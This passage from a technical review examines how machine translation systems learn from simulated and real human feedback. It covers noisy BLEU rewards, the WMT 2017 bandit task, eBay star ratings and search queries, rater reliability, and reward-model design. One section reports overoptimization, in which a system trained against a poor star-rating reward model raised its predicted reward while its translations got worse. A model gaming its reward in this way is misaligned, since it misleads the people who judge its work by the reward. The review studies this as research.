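Earlier simulations treated the user's score as exactly the quantity to optimize. Nguyen and colleagues instead took sentence-level BLEU as the true quality s, between 0 and 1, and distorted it in three ways before giving it to the learner. The table applies each distortion to a score of 0.38, about the average for their German-English system.

| Distortion | Rule | 0.38 becomes |
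|---|---|---|
| Coarse bins | round(g × s) / g | 0.4 if g = 5, or 0 if g = 1 |
| Variance | random draw from a normal distribution around s | between 0.14 and 0.62 about two times in three |
| Skew | s to the power ρ | 0.02 if ρ = 4 (harsh), or 0.79 if ρ = 0.25 (lenient) |

They fitted the variance to real adequacy ratings that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had given 7,200 sentences, with several ratings per sentence. They took a sentence's average rating, s, as its true quality and measured how much individual ratings varied around it. On a scale of 0 to 100, the standard deviation was 0.64s − 0.02 for averages below 50 and 67 − 0.67s for those above. Raters therefore agreed about very good and very bad translations but disagreed about the rest. A translation with an average of 50 could easily be rated anywhere from 20 to 80.

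This may understate how inconsistent real users are, because the Mechanical Turk workers saw a reference next to each translation, which a shopper or a Facebook user would not have.

### What the simulated ratings achieved

The experiments used transcripts of TED talks. Nguyen and colleagues trained each system on references for about 190,000 sentences, then for one pass on ratings of its translations of about 165,000 sentences. They measured per-sentence BLEU, the average score of the translations the system sampled while learning, and held-out BLEU, the score on unseen test sentences when the system chose the most probable word at each step. For comparison, they also trained the same starting system for one pass on the references for the rated sentences.

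| System and measure | Start | Gain from ratings | Gain from references |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-English, per-sentence | 38.26 | 2.82 | 0.07 |
| German-English, held-out | 24.94 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Chinese-English, per-sentence | 32.79 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Chinese-English, held-out | 13.73 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Weak German-English, held-out | 19.63 | 1.61 | 3.94 |
| Weak Chinese-English, held-out | 9.34 | 0.92 | 2.31 |

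Five passes of ratings raised the per-sentence gains to 6.73 and 4.56 points. These gains mostly reflect better translations of familiar sentences, because over 95 percent of the rated sentences had already appeared in the supervised training data. Per-sentence BLEU is also measured on random samples, so a system can improve it just by sampling its less probable words less often.

Held-out BLEU is the fairer measure, and on it ratings did about as well as references, slightly better for German and slightly worse for Chinese. The overlap distorts this comparison too, because the systems had already made ten passes over nearly all of those references and had little left to learn from them. For systems that had made only one pass, shown in the last two rows of the table, references helped more than twice as much as ratings.

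The systems still improved when the ratings were coarse, skewed or noisy. With six or more bins, the per-sentence gain was the same as with exact scores, and ratings of 0 or 1 still gave a gain of at least one point. Skew usually cut the gain by less than a tenth, although the harshest setting cut it by 35 percent for Chinese. Variance did the most damage. About a fifth of the human variance caused no loss, but the full human level cut the gain by about 30 percent in both languages. Held-out BLEU followed a similar pattern.

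These tests were easier than real use in one respect, because Nguyen and colleagues distorted the scores only during the rating stage, after the critic had learned from five passes of undistorted scores. A company starting with only noisy ratings would not have such a critic.

### The WMT 2017 shared task

The competition that Amazon and Heidelberg University organized for WMT, the annual machine translation conference, was a harder test. Entrants started with systems trained mainly on news, parliamentary and web text, and had to adapt them to German product descriptions from Amazon. They could practice on 40,000 sentences as often as they liked before the final run on about 1.3 million sentences.

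WMT's task page (2017) had announced feedback based on several quality measures, but the service that Sokolov and colleagues describe returned only sentence-level BLEU, which was a poor fit for product descriptions. Editors had produced the references by rewriting machine translations for shoppers, correcting typos, expanding abbreviations and removing irrelevant details. About half came from the opposite translation direction, so the reference was the seller's original English, sometimes of poor quality. In an example from Wisniewski (2017), *LIMSI Submission for WMT’17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning*, the accurate translation "simply brilliant and totally cool!" scored 0.009, while a product number copied from the source scored 1.

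The organizers entered several systems of their own. The other entrants were the University of Maryland and LIMSI, a laboratory near Paris. The main measure was the sum of all scores during the final run, which also reflects any score lost to exploration. The last column of the table shows that sum divided by the number of sentences.

| System | Learned from scores | Total score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
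| Neural system trained on the product references | no | 780,580 | 0.601 |
| Maryland, selected training data | no | 248,333 | 0.191 |
| Neural learner, expected loss | yes | 237,663 | 0.183 |
| Statistical system, static | no | 229,622 | 0.177 |
| Best statistical learner | yes | 225,535 | 0.174 |
| Neural system, static | no | 222,066 | 0.171 |
| Neural learner with running-average baseline | yes | 212,703 | 0.164 |

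One neural learner beat its static counterpart, by 7 percent. That closed about 3 percent of the gap to the system trained on the product references, but the comparison is unfair because those references were also used for scoring, which made that system's score too high. The running-average baseline had helped in the French-English simulations, but here the neural learner that used it scored below the static system. None of the three statistical learners beat the static statistical system. Sokolov and colleagues conclude that both kinds of learner could outperform their static counterparts, but the total scores support this only for the neural kind.

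The organizers also inserted the same 4,000 test sentences at twelve points in the run. The neural learner caught up with the static systems on average sentence-level BLEU, which was the reward, but trailed them throughout on corpus BLEU. Corpus BLEU, the usual standard in translation research, pools the word counts of all the sentences. At times it fell while the sentence-level average was still rising.

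The winning system did not use the scores for training. Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*, collected German product sentences from the service and selected the part of the permitted training data that most resembled them. Training on the best selection, about 30 percent of the data, raised average BLEU on the practice sentences from 18.7 to 20.2.

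They then applied actor-critic learning to a system trained this way. Performance first dropped by about three BLEU points, because the algorithm has to sample translations and can't always show its best guess, and recovered after about 40,000 practice sentences. That figure may understate the feedback needed, since the critic had already trained on 320,000 scored translations from the practice service. A programming error left the final run incomplete.

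The LIMSI system learned to predict scores from 32 features of a translation, and used the predictions to choose among candidate translations. For each new sentence, a rule called UCB1 then decided whether to use this adapted system or the original one. It picks the system with the higher value of

average score so far + √(2 × log t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the rule has chosen that system. The second term gives a system that has had few chances a bonus, so the rule keeps trying it occasionally. On the practice data UCB1 chose the original system 91 percent of the time, and would have done better to choose it always: its total score was 6,534, against 6,970 for the original system alone. Wisniewski suggests that the predictions may have been too inaccurate. Their mean squared error was about 0.06, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.24, while the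 original system's average score was only about 0.17.

### Highlighting correct words

To get more precise feedback than a single score, Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed asking users to highlight the correct parts of a translation. The three worked at eBay, whose users often know only the target language but can still recognize a sensible phrase. Training maximizes

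Σ wᵢ × log p(wordᵢ | source, preceding words),

where wᵢ is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other. This is ordinary maximum likelihood training on the system's own output, except that the algorithm ignores the words nobody highlighted. Those words still serve as context for the ones that follow. The method needs no exploration, so the system can learn offline.

No collection of human highlights existed, so the researchers simulated them by marking the longest unbroken run of words that a translation shared with its reference. In the thunderstorm example this marks "Heavy thunderstorm over the" in the wrong translation and only "the capital" in the fair one. They tested the method on German-English news and on English-Spanish product text from eBay:

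| Further training | German-English BLEU | English-Spanish BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Own translations, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| One weight per sentence | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Highlighted words | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| References | 34.3 | 42.6 |

Nearly half of the improvement with highlights came from training on the system's own translations, which requires no feedback. Highlights added a further 0.9 points for German and 3.2 for Spanish. They also beat a weak form of sentence-level feedback. Its sentence weights were never negative, so training could not push the system away from bad translations as a policy gradient with a baseline does.

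Petrushkov and colleagues think the method works because many phrases translate the same way in different sentences. Their example is the German word "vorüber" ("over", in the sense of finished). The original system had translated it correctly in three of nine training sentences where the reference had "over", and each time the simulated user highlighted "is over". After training on this feedback, the system correctly translated "Die Krise ist vorüber" as "The crisis is over", while the system trained without feedback produced "The crisis is above all".

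They also simulated careless users. Leaving out a quarter of the highlights made little difference, but mistaken highlights were more harmful. Spanish BLEU fell from 38.8 to 38.1 when 10 percent of the highlights were wrong, and to 35.6 when half were wrong, the same score as with no feedback.

### Random noise and human error

Simulated mistakes like these are easier to learn from than many human ones. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the distorted score depended only on the original score, so two translations with the same BLEU were distorted in the same way, whatever errors they contained. The researchers acknowledge that real noise probably depends on the content. The simulated random errors average out to zero, so the system still improves with enough ratings, and the skewed scores keep translations in the same order of quality.

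People may instead make the same mistake repeatedly. In the earlier example with three translations, an average update changed the logits of A, B and C by −0.005, +0.087 and −0.082. Suppose C reads well but has the wrong meaning, and users who can't read the source rate it 1.0 when it deserves 0.2. The changes become −0.085, +0.039 and +0.046. C, the worst translation, then gains the most, and more ratings of the same kind reinforce the error.

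None of these four studies used human judgments of the final translations either. The rewards and the test scores both measured overlap with reference translations, so the experiments show that a system can improve on one such measure by learning from a closely related one. They did not test whether readers would have noticed an improvement.

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared simulated highlights with human ones. Ten annotators, most of them translation students, highlighted the wrong words in German translations of TED talks. The simulated highlights were too harsh, because they treated valid wordings as errors when the reference used different ones. The human highlights were inconsistent, with agreement between annotators of only 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

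Training on about 1,000 of these marked sentences nevertheless raised BLEU from 23.9 to 24.6, compared with 24.1 for words marked at random. When the researchers reduced each annotator's markings to a single score per sentence, BLEU reached 24.5. Word-level feedback therefore had almost no advantage here, whereas it had a clear one in the eBay simulation, though this experiment used far fewer sentences.

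## User logs: star ratings and search clicks at eBay

Kreutzer and colleagues trained translation systems on records of what shoppers had done on eBay's website, instead of simulating users with a formula. They used two logs of English product titles that eBay had automatically translated into Spanish. One log contained star ratings of the translations, and the other contained the search queries that had led shoppers to click on a translated title. Training on the ratings brought no measurable benefit, while training on the queries brought some, though less than the headline results suggest.

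### The rating widget and its data

When a shopper moved the mouse over a translated title on a product page, eBay showed the English original and invited the shopper to rate the translation on a five-star scale. It stored the original, the translation and the rating. eBay had disabled the feature by the time Kreutzer finished her thesis.

The log contained 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, which the researchers averaged for each title and rescaled to between 0 and 1. Only 34 percent of the titles had more than one rating, so averaging could remove little of the noise. For the other 46,000 or so, the reward came from a single shopper. The ratings were also mostly high. Kreutzer and colleagues write that half of the titles had five stars, but the count in their appendix is 40,064, or 58 percent. eBay supplied the ratings only in aggregate, so the researchers couldn't exclude careless raters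 or correct for harsh and generous ones.

### Did the stars measure translation quality?

To check the ratings, three bilingual annotators independently gave stars to a balanced sample of 1,000 titles. Unlike the shoppers, they had instructions that defined every star level. One star meant an error serious enough to mislead a buyer about the product, four meant that all the information was there, and five meant that the translation was also correct and fluent. The correlation between the annotators' average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05, or practically zero.

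The experts also agreed little with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is strict for star ratings because it treats four stars against five as no closer than one against five. Still, expert ratings this inconsistent were unlikely to correlate strongly with anything, so the correlation of −0.05 doesn't prove that the shoppers were at fault.

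Three other annotators had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with each of 2,000 shopper ratings. Their kappa was 0.45, and the majority agreed with 42.3 percent of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. This sample was also balanced. If that means it had about as many low ratings as high ones, agreement over the whole log was probably higher than 42.3 percent, because most ratings in the log were high. But a learning algorithm needs credible low ratings to learn which translations to avoid.

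One published example is a packet of seeds called "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP". eBay's translation was "Bean Bush tres colores: Amarillo Berggold, púrpura y verde Top Crop King". Shoppers gave it one star and the experts an average of 4.66, and the other annotators judged the shoppers' rating incorrect. One star looks harsh, but the experts' score is hard to reconcile with their instructions, because the translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English and breaks up the name of the purple variety by moving "King" to the end.

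Kreutzer and colleagues give several reasons why a shopper's stars may not express translation quality:

- The shopper may be reacting to the product, its photo or the way a purchase went.
- Some people may rate maliciously.
- A rating doesn't reveal whether it concerns accuracy or fluency.
- The English titles vary in quality, and most are strings of keywords, not sentences.

Kreutzer's thesis adds that shoppers may not understand the English original. Petrushkov and colleagues also note that shoppers have no common guidelines, so each rates according to personal expectations and knowledge.

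### Real stars against shuffled stars

Before using the ratings, the researchers trained their translation system on 2.7 million sentence pairs of public text, including parliamentary debates and film subtitles but no product titles. After this training, it scored 28.38 BLEU on a test set of 1,000 titles with reference translations. The translations in the log came from a different system, which eBay used in production.

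The first experiment used deterministic propensity matching, the offline method described earlier, with the average star rating as the reward. The trained system scored 28.19 BLEU. As a control, the researchers randomly reassigned the ratings among the translations and trained again, which gave the same score. If the ratings had contained information the system could use, reassigning them should have lowered the score.

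A simulation on eBay titles makes it unlikely that the scores were equal because the method doesn't work for neural systems. The researchers took 62,162 titles with human translations and used sentence-level BLEU as the reward. The method reached 30.19 BLEU with the correct rewards and 28.20 with shuffled ones, so it can learn when the feedback is informative.

The simulation was also easier because its logged translations came from the same system that later learned from them, while the star ratings were for another system's translations. Unreliable ratings are the most plausible cause of the failure, but this comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Heidelberg University's lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also present this explanation as a conjecture. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) make the claim more firmly in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in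 Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, citing the eBay logs as an example of noise that can prevent learning completely.

### A reward model trained on stars

The researchers also tried the doubly controlled objective. They trained its reward model on the star ratings and a second one on simulated BLEU scores for comparison. On held-out data, the BLEU model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the actual scores. The star model's correlation was 0.12, and its typical error was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kreutzer and colleagues blame the variance and skew of the ratings. A model that minimizes squared error tends to predict values near the average, which is a poor guess when most ratings are at the top of the scale.

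In her thesis, Kreutzer tested the star model on deliberately damaged translations. The starting system's translations of the test titles had an average predicted reward of 53.93 out of 100. Shuffling the words in each translation cut BLEU to 4.87 but lowered the predicted reward by only 0.6 points. An empty translation received 28.89. Replacing the translation with the unchanged English title slightly raised the predicted reward.

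Training against this reward model increased the predicted reward by 1.49 points. BLEU barely changed, at 28.41, while the translation error rate rose from 57.6 to 64.3. This rate is the number of edits needed to turn an output into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. The system had learned to produce translations that the reward model scored too highly, an example of the overoptimization described at the start.

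### Copying the production system

A much simpler approach, training directly on the logged translations as if they were references, worked far better. The ratings could then be used only to decide which translations to include.

Plain maximum likelihood training on the whole log raised BLEU to 31.98. A mixed objective did better by adding minimum risk training, in which the system samples five translations of each title and scores each one with sentence-level BLEU against the logged translation. Training maximizes

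The expected BLEU score over the five samples is Σ q(y | x) × BLEU(y, logged translation), where q(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / (sum of the same expression over the five samples).

The samples therefore share a fixed total probability, which training shifts from those least like the logged translation to those most like it. A small exponent α keeps the most probable sample from dominating. If one sample is a hundred times as probable as another, an α of 0.05 reduces the ratio of their weights to about 1.26.

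| Training data and method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 |
| Real stars as reward | 28.19 |
| Shuffled stars as reward | 28.19 |
| Stars with a reward model | 28.41 |
| All logged translations, maximum likelihood | 31.98 |
| All logged translations, mixed objective | 34.47 |
| Five-star translations only, mixed objective | 34.35 |
| Random subset of equal size, mixed objective | 34.16 |

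The last three rows compare training sets chosen with and without the ratings. All three systems were trained in the same way on product titles that eBay's production system had translated, and all three gained about six points. The five-star set beat a random set of the same size by only 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant, and adding back all the titles with lower ratings did no harm. If five stars had been a reliable sign of a good translation, the five-star set should have clearly beaten the random one. The gain must therefore have come from what the three sets had in common, the vocabulary and keyword style of product titles. The starting system had been trained on parliamentary and film language, and it could learn this style from the log without ratings. Petrushkov and colleagues' simulation had also shown a gain from training on unrated translations of eBay text.

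This test could still have missed a small benefit from the stars, because 55 percent of the titles in the random subset also had five stars. Training on only the low-rated titles would have given a sharper contrast, but the researchers did not report such a run.

The same mixed objective reached 34.79 BLEU with the 62,162 human translations from the simulation, so the production system's output was nearly as useful for training as human references. But eBay already had the production system, and Kreutzer and colleagues did not report its BLEU score. They measured their gains, including the six points, from a general-purpose starting system, so their results don't show whether any of the new systems would have given shoppers better translations.

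### A reward from search queries

The second log came from eBay's search engine, where translation took place twice:

1. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, and eBay translated it into English.
2. The search engine found matching products, and eBay translated their titles into Spanish.
3. When the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored the query, its translation, the English title and the Spanish title.

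The researchers dropped entries whose query was the same in both languages. They also dropped entries whose English title lacked over 90 percent of the words in the translated query, since these probably reflected a bad query translation or a bad search result. That left 164,065 entries, 15 percent of the original collection but more than twice the number of rated titles.

The researchers assumed that people who type a query want to find the product, and that a title in their own words will probably satisfy them. They therefore used a reward called query recall, which is the fraction of the query's words that appear in the translated title. In their example, a shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). eBay's translation of the title contained "bicicleta" but rendered "lock" as "cerradura" and "bloqueo" instead of "candado", so the recall is 0.5.

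The formula printed in the paper doesn't give this result. It counts the matching words in the title and divides by the length of the title:

recall = (1/T) × Σ match(yₜ, q),

where match is 1 if the title word yₜ occurs in the query q and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of words in the title. The example title has 16 words, two of which match because "bicicleta" occurs twice, so the formula gives 2/16, or 0.125. Dividing by the two words of the query gives the published 0.5, provided that a repeated word counts only once. Kreutzer and colleagues also describe titles with a recall of 1 as containing all the query words, which only fits division by query length. In her thesis, Kreutzer divides by query length but still counts every matching title word, which would give 1 for this example.

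Clicks play only a small part in the method, despite its name. A title enters the log only if a shopper clicks on it, but the reward comes from comparing its translation with the query. Because the query remains available, the algorithm can score any new translation of the same title, which star ratings do not allow without a reward model. The query can also supply part of the translation, as when a shopper types "candado", the preferred Spanish word for "lock". Kreutzer and colleagues stress that the system learned without human references, which is true of whole titles, but a query is more like a fragment of a reference than a rating.

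### Training word by word

Since the algorithm can check each word against the query, the researchers gave every word its own reward of 1 or 0 instead of one score for the whole title. (Their printed objective multiplies these rewards together, so one unmatched word would reduce the whole product to zero. Presumably the software weighted the words separately, as the accompanying text suggests.)

A system trained on this reward alone would learn to output only query words. The researchers therefore combined the reward with maximum likelihood training on the logged translations, which preserved the rest of the title.

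Near matches also counted, to allow for typing errors and different word endings. A word matched a query word if the number of letter changes between them was below 3 or below 30 percent of the word's length, whichever limit was higher. Short words with different meanings could therefore match, such as "casas" (houses) and "cajas" (boxes), which differ by one letter.

### What the query reward added

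The researchers measured query recall on another 2,000 titles from the search log. For BLEU and the error rate, they used the same 1,000 test titles as before.

| System | BLEU | Error rate | Query recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| Trained on human references | 34.79 | 48.56 | 51.89 |
| Trained on rated titles, ratings ignored | 34.47 | 47.97 | 62.92 |
| Trained on clicked titles, queries ignored | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
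| Trained with the word-level query reward | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |
| Logged translations from the production system | not reported | not reported | 65.33 |

Kreutzer and colleagues present the system trained with the query reward as a success for implicit feedback, reporting gains of 6 BLEU points and 12 points of query recall over the starting system. Recall rose from 45.96 to 68.12, a gain of 22.16 points, so the reported 12 appears to be an error. Kreutzer's thesis repeats it.

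The reward is best judged against the system that trained on the same clicked titles but ignored the queries. That system gained 6.01 of the 6.14 BLEU points. The remaining 0.13 is tiny, and although the note to the results in the 2018 paper implies that it is statistically significant, Kreutzer states in her thesis that it isn't. The reward did lower the error rate by one more point.

The reward made a clear difference in recall. Of the 22.16-point gain, 17.25 points came from copying the log and 4.91 from the reward. The reward's contribution took the new system past the production system's 65.33, which neither of the copying systems had reached. The system trained on human references had much lower recall, presumably because the translators who wrote them often chose different words from the ones shoppers type.

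The clicks themselves contributed little. The system trained on star-rated titles had no search data, yet its recall was within 0.3 points of that of the system trained on more than twice as many clicked titles. The queries were useful as a source of preferred words during training, but using recall to pick good translations from the log didn't help. Training only on the 61,965 titles that contained every query word gave 34.17 BLEU, against 34.13 for a random subset of the same size.

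Some of the published examples show what the system learned from the reward. In the title of a drill attachment, the starting system had translated "drill" as "perforadora" and "attachment" as "adjuntos", a word used for email attachments. The new system chose "taladro" and "accesorio", as one of the human translators had. For a set of makeup brushes, it used "brochas", the word in the shoppers' queries, but translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable institution, where the production system had correctly used "base". For a set of shoe boxes for men and women, it took "para" ("for") from the query but omitted the mention of women.

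Query recall can't detect such mistakes because it measures only whether the words the shopper typed appear in the translation. It was both the reward and the measure of success, as BLEU had been in the simulations. The researchers didn't ask shoppers to compare the new translations with the old ones, and they left a trial in eBay's live system to future work.

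## Controlled rating studies: how reliable and useful human scores are

eBay's star ratings may have failed because human scores are too inconsistent to train a translation system, or because eBay collected them badly. In 2018 Kreutzer and colleagues tested the second explanation in the reliability study mentioned at the start. They gave bilingual students a controlled rating task, measured how well the students agreed, and trained reward models and a translation system on their ratings.

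### Scores and comparisons of the same translations

The study used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations. One came from a general-purpose system and the other from a version of it trained further on TED talks. The researchers chose pairs of similar length whose overlap with the reference differed strongly.

Sixteen students scored the 800 translations from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Fourteen compared the two translations in each pair and could state no preference. They saw the German original but no reference translation. A quarter of the material appeared twice, to test whether each rater gave the same judgment both times. The published statistics imply that every rater judged every item, which makes about 16,000 scores and 7,000 comparisons.

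The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement uses pairs of ratings of the same translation, and expected disagreement uses all pairs in the pool. Suppose one rater gives three translations 5, 4 and 3 points, and a harsher rater gives them 4, 3 and 2. The two ratings of each translation differ by one point, so the observed disagreement is 1. The six ratings form fifteen pairs, whose average squared difference gives an expected disagreement of 2.2. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/2.2, or about 0.55.

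These two raters rank the translations identically. Standardizing the scores, which means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, turns both sets into +1.22, 0 and −1.22 and raises alpha to 1.

| Feedback | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Scores, standardized | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Standardized, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
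| Standardized, most disputed translations removed | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Comparisons, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Comparisons, most disputed pairs removed | 0.35 | 0.57 |

An alpha of 0.23 is low. Two scores for the same translation disagreed 77 percent as much as two scores picked at random.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found no clear advantage in having raters compare two translations instead of scoring one. Agreement between raters was practically the same for both tasks. Raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and with about fifteen raters per task the study could only have detected a large difference. The raters, who were students, found comparing slightly easier, rating it 5.69 on a scale from 1 (very difficult)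 to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for scoring. Many researchers believe that people judge more reliably when comparing. The paper traces the method to a 1927 paper by Thurstone and cites studies in which it made teachers' assessments of student writing more consistent.

The two tasks were difficult for different reasons. Scorers had trouble weighing one kind of error against another. For example, scores varied widely for a translation that rendered the first sentence of its source well ("Find out how you would survive") but omitted the second. Comparisons were difficult when the translations were of similar quality, and raters split almost evenly over them. They were easy when one translation contained an obvious blunder, and all the raters preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities".

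The higher values in the table should be treated with caution. To reach 0.51, the researchers dropped half of the scorers, using a self-agreement threshold they chose after trying many. For comparisons, they used a different threshold and kept only five of the fourteen raters, so the gap between 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for comparisons doesn't show that scores are more reliable. Removing the items on which raters disagree most also raises agreement almost by definition.

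### Which feedback made the better reward model

Kreutzer and colleagues next trained a reward model on each kind of feedback. The regression model learned to predict a translation's average standardized score. The Bradley–Terry model learned to predict the share of raters who preferred each translation in a pair.

Eight hundred translations are very few for a neural network, so the researchers added 90,000 machine translations of general text, nine for each of 10,000 source sentences, scored with sentence-level BLEU. During training, the algorithm drew a batch from this extra data 80 percent of the time and from the human judgments the other 20 percent.

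The researchers tested the models by having them assign rewards to 1,314 unseen translations, then comparing the ranking by reward with the ranking by translation error rate. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The ideal value here is −1, because a good translation should have a high reward and a low error rate.

| Source of the feedback | Regression | Bradley–Terry |
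|---|---|---|
| Simulated from BLEU | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Human raters | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Consistent human raters only | −0.23 | −0.13 |

Both models ranked translations poorly, but the regression model did better. The researchers concluded that human scores are more useful than human comparisons for estimating translation quality. However, the gap between the models is at least as large in the first row, which involved no human feedback, so it can't be due only to how people score and compare translations.

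Two features of the experiment's design could also explain the result. The regression model learned from 800 scored translations, while the Bradley–Terry model learned from 400 pairs. The test also ranked translations of different sentences against one another, but a Bradley–Terry model learns only which of two translations of the same sentence is better. Its training doesn't place easy and difficult sentences on a common scale.

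### A gain of about one BLEU point

The researchers then used the reward models to adapt the general-purpose system to TED talks. The system sampled five translations of each sentence, and a reward model scored them. A running average of rewards served as the baseline.

The procedure had no KL penalty. To keep the samples close to text that the reward model could score reliably, the researchers divided the logits by a temperature of 0.5 before applying the softmax. This squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. In the earlier example, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the system would sample the most probable translation more often.

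The starting system scored 27.0 BLEU:

| Training method | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Logged scores, no reward model | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Regression reward model | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Regression, consistent raters only | 28.1 | not tested |
| Unlimited scores computed from references | not applicable | 32.5 |

The best system trained on human feedback gained 1.1 points. Training on references for the TED talks could add up to 7 points, about six times as much. The smaller gain is still notable because the reward model generalized from a small sample, whereas training directly on the logged scores gained only 0.5 points.

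It is less clear how much of the gain came from the human judgments. The researchers don't report the obvious control, a reward model trained only on the 90,000 BLEU-scored translations. Human and simulated feedback gave nearly the same results, which could mean that the students' scores were as informative as BLEU or that most of the gain came from the extra data shared by both models. The 0.5-point gain from logged scores is also hard to attribute to the scores. Half of the logged translations came from the system already adapted to TED talks, so simply imitating them might have helped, as it did with eBay's logs. The researchers evaluated the final systems only with automatic measures.

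They also argue that reliable ratings produce better reward models, which produce better translations. Their own experiment gives this little support. Filtering raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.51 but improved the reward model's ranking only slightly and left BLEU unchanged.

Averaging may explain why. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k raters has a reliability of k × α / (1 + (k − 1) × α), where α is the reliability of one rater. Averaging sixteen raters with an α of 0.28 gives a reliability of about 0.86, and averaging eight with an α of 0.51 gives about 0.89. Filtering therefore had little left to improve, and the training data, though small, was much cleaner than the alphas suggest. Most of eBay's titles, by contrast, had only one rating. The study therefore supports training on carefully collected, averaged scores, but it doesn't show that a company could learn from one casual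 rating per translation.

### Ratings and comparisons since 2018

Later citations have sometimes overstated the 2018 finding. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) write that the 2018 paper showed comparisons of translations to be less reliable than 5-point ratings, but the original paper calls the two comparable.

Comparisons have nevertheless become the usual choice for training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry reward model canonical. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) calls it the most popular and notes that regression models have received less attention, although they have topped a leading benchmark several times.

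*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, is the closest modern counterpart to the 2018 experiment. Annotators scored two responses to the same prompt on 5-point scales, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of judgment, starting from a 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

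| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

In the weighted version, a pair marked "much better" counts three times as much in training as one marked "slightly better". This benchmark compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't favor regression as the 2018 ranking test may have. Regression still scored 1.5 points higher than plain comparisons, but the lead shrank to 0.3 points when the comparisons included the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the judgments.

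They also found that each format captures information the other misses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5 percent of cases. Such preferences could explain why the combined model did best.

Their reliability data is harder to interpret. Agreement on comparisons was 0.49 before filtering, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.88 after they removed outlying judgments and pairs without a clear winner. Agreement on the published helpfulness scores was 0.79, but those scores had not been filtered in the same way. The annotators had also scored both responses just before comparing them, so the two sets of judgments were not independent.

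Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a theoretical argument for recording how strongly raters prefer one response to another. They prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the model people would prefer overall. For example, one model might avoid a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another writes slightly better on two others. The second model would win two of the three comparisons, although most people would choose the first.

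To show how strongly they preferred one response to another, five labelers said how much they would pay to replace the worse one with the better. They made over 25,000 such judgments and estimated that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing a winner. In a test with models that differed on only three prompts, training on the amounts selected the model the labeler preferred in 90.3 percent of cases, against 83.3 percent for training on winners alone. In full-scale chatbot training, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 percent), but the gap widened to about four points when larger amounts counted for more.

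This supports graded comparisons more than it supports star ratings. Whitfill and Slocum consider an ordinary 5-point scale unsuitable for their purpose because a score of five is not meaningfully five times as good as a score of one.

Other recent studies use language models as judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that adding distracting features to a response reversed about 35 percent of a language model's comparisons but only 9 percent of its absolute scores. For translation, *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that showing two translations side by side improved three language models' rankings of accuracy and fluency, but not their ability to locate errors. The first finding favors absolute scores and the second partly favors side-by-side comparison, but neither shows how consistent human raters are.

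Later work therefore supports only part of the 2018 result. Human scores can train a reward model at least as well as comparisons that record only the winner, but most of the advantage disappears when the comparisons also record how much better the winner was. None of the later studies repeats the original test of reliability with separate groups of raters.

### Judging the parts of a query

Star ratings and comparisons don't show which words were wrong. Lawrence and Riezler collected more detailed judgments for a semantic parser, a system that turns a question into a formal database query. Their parser answered English questions about OpenStreetMap, a map of the world that volunteers annotate.

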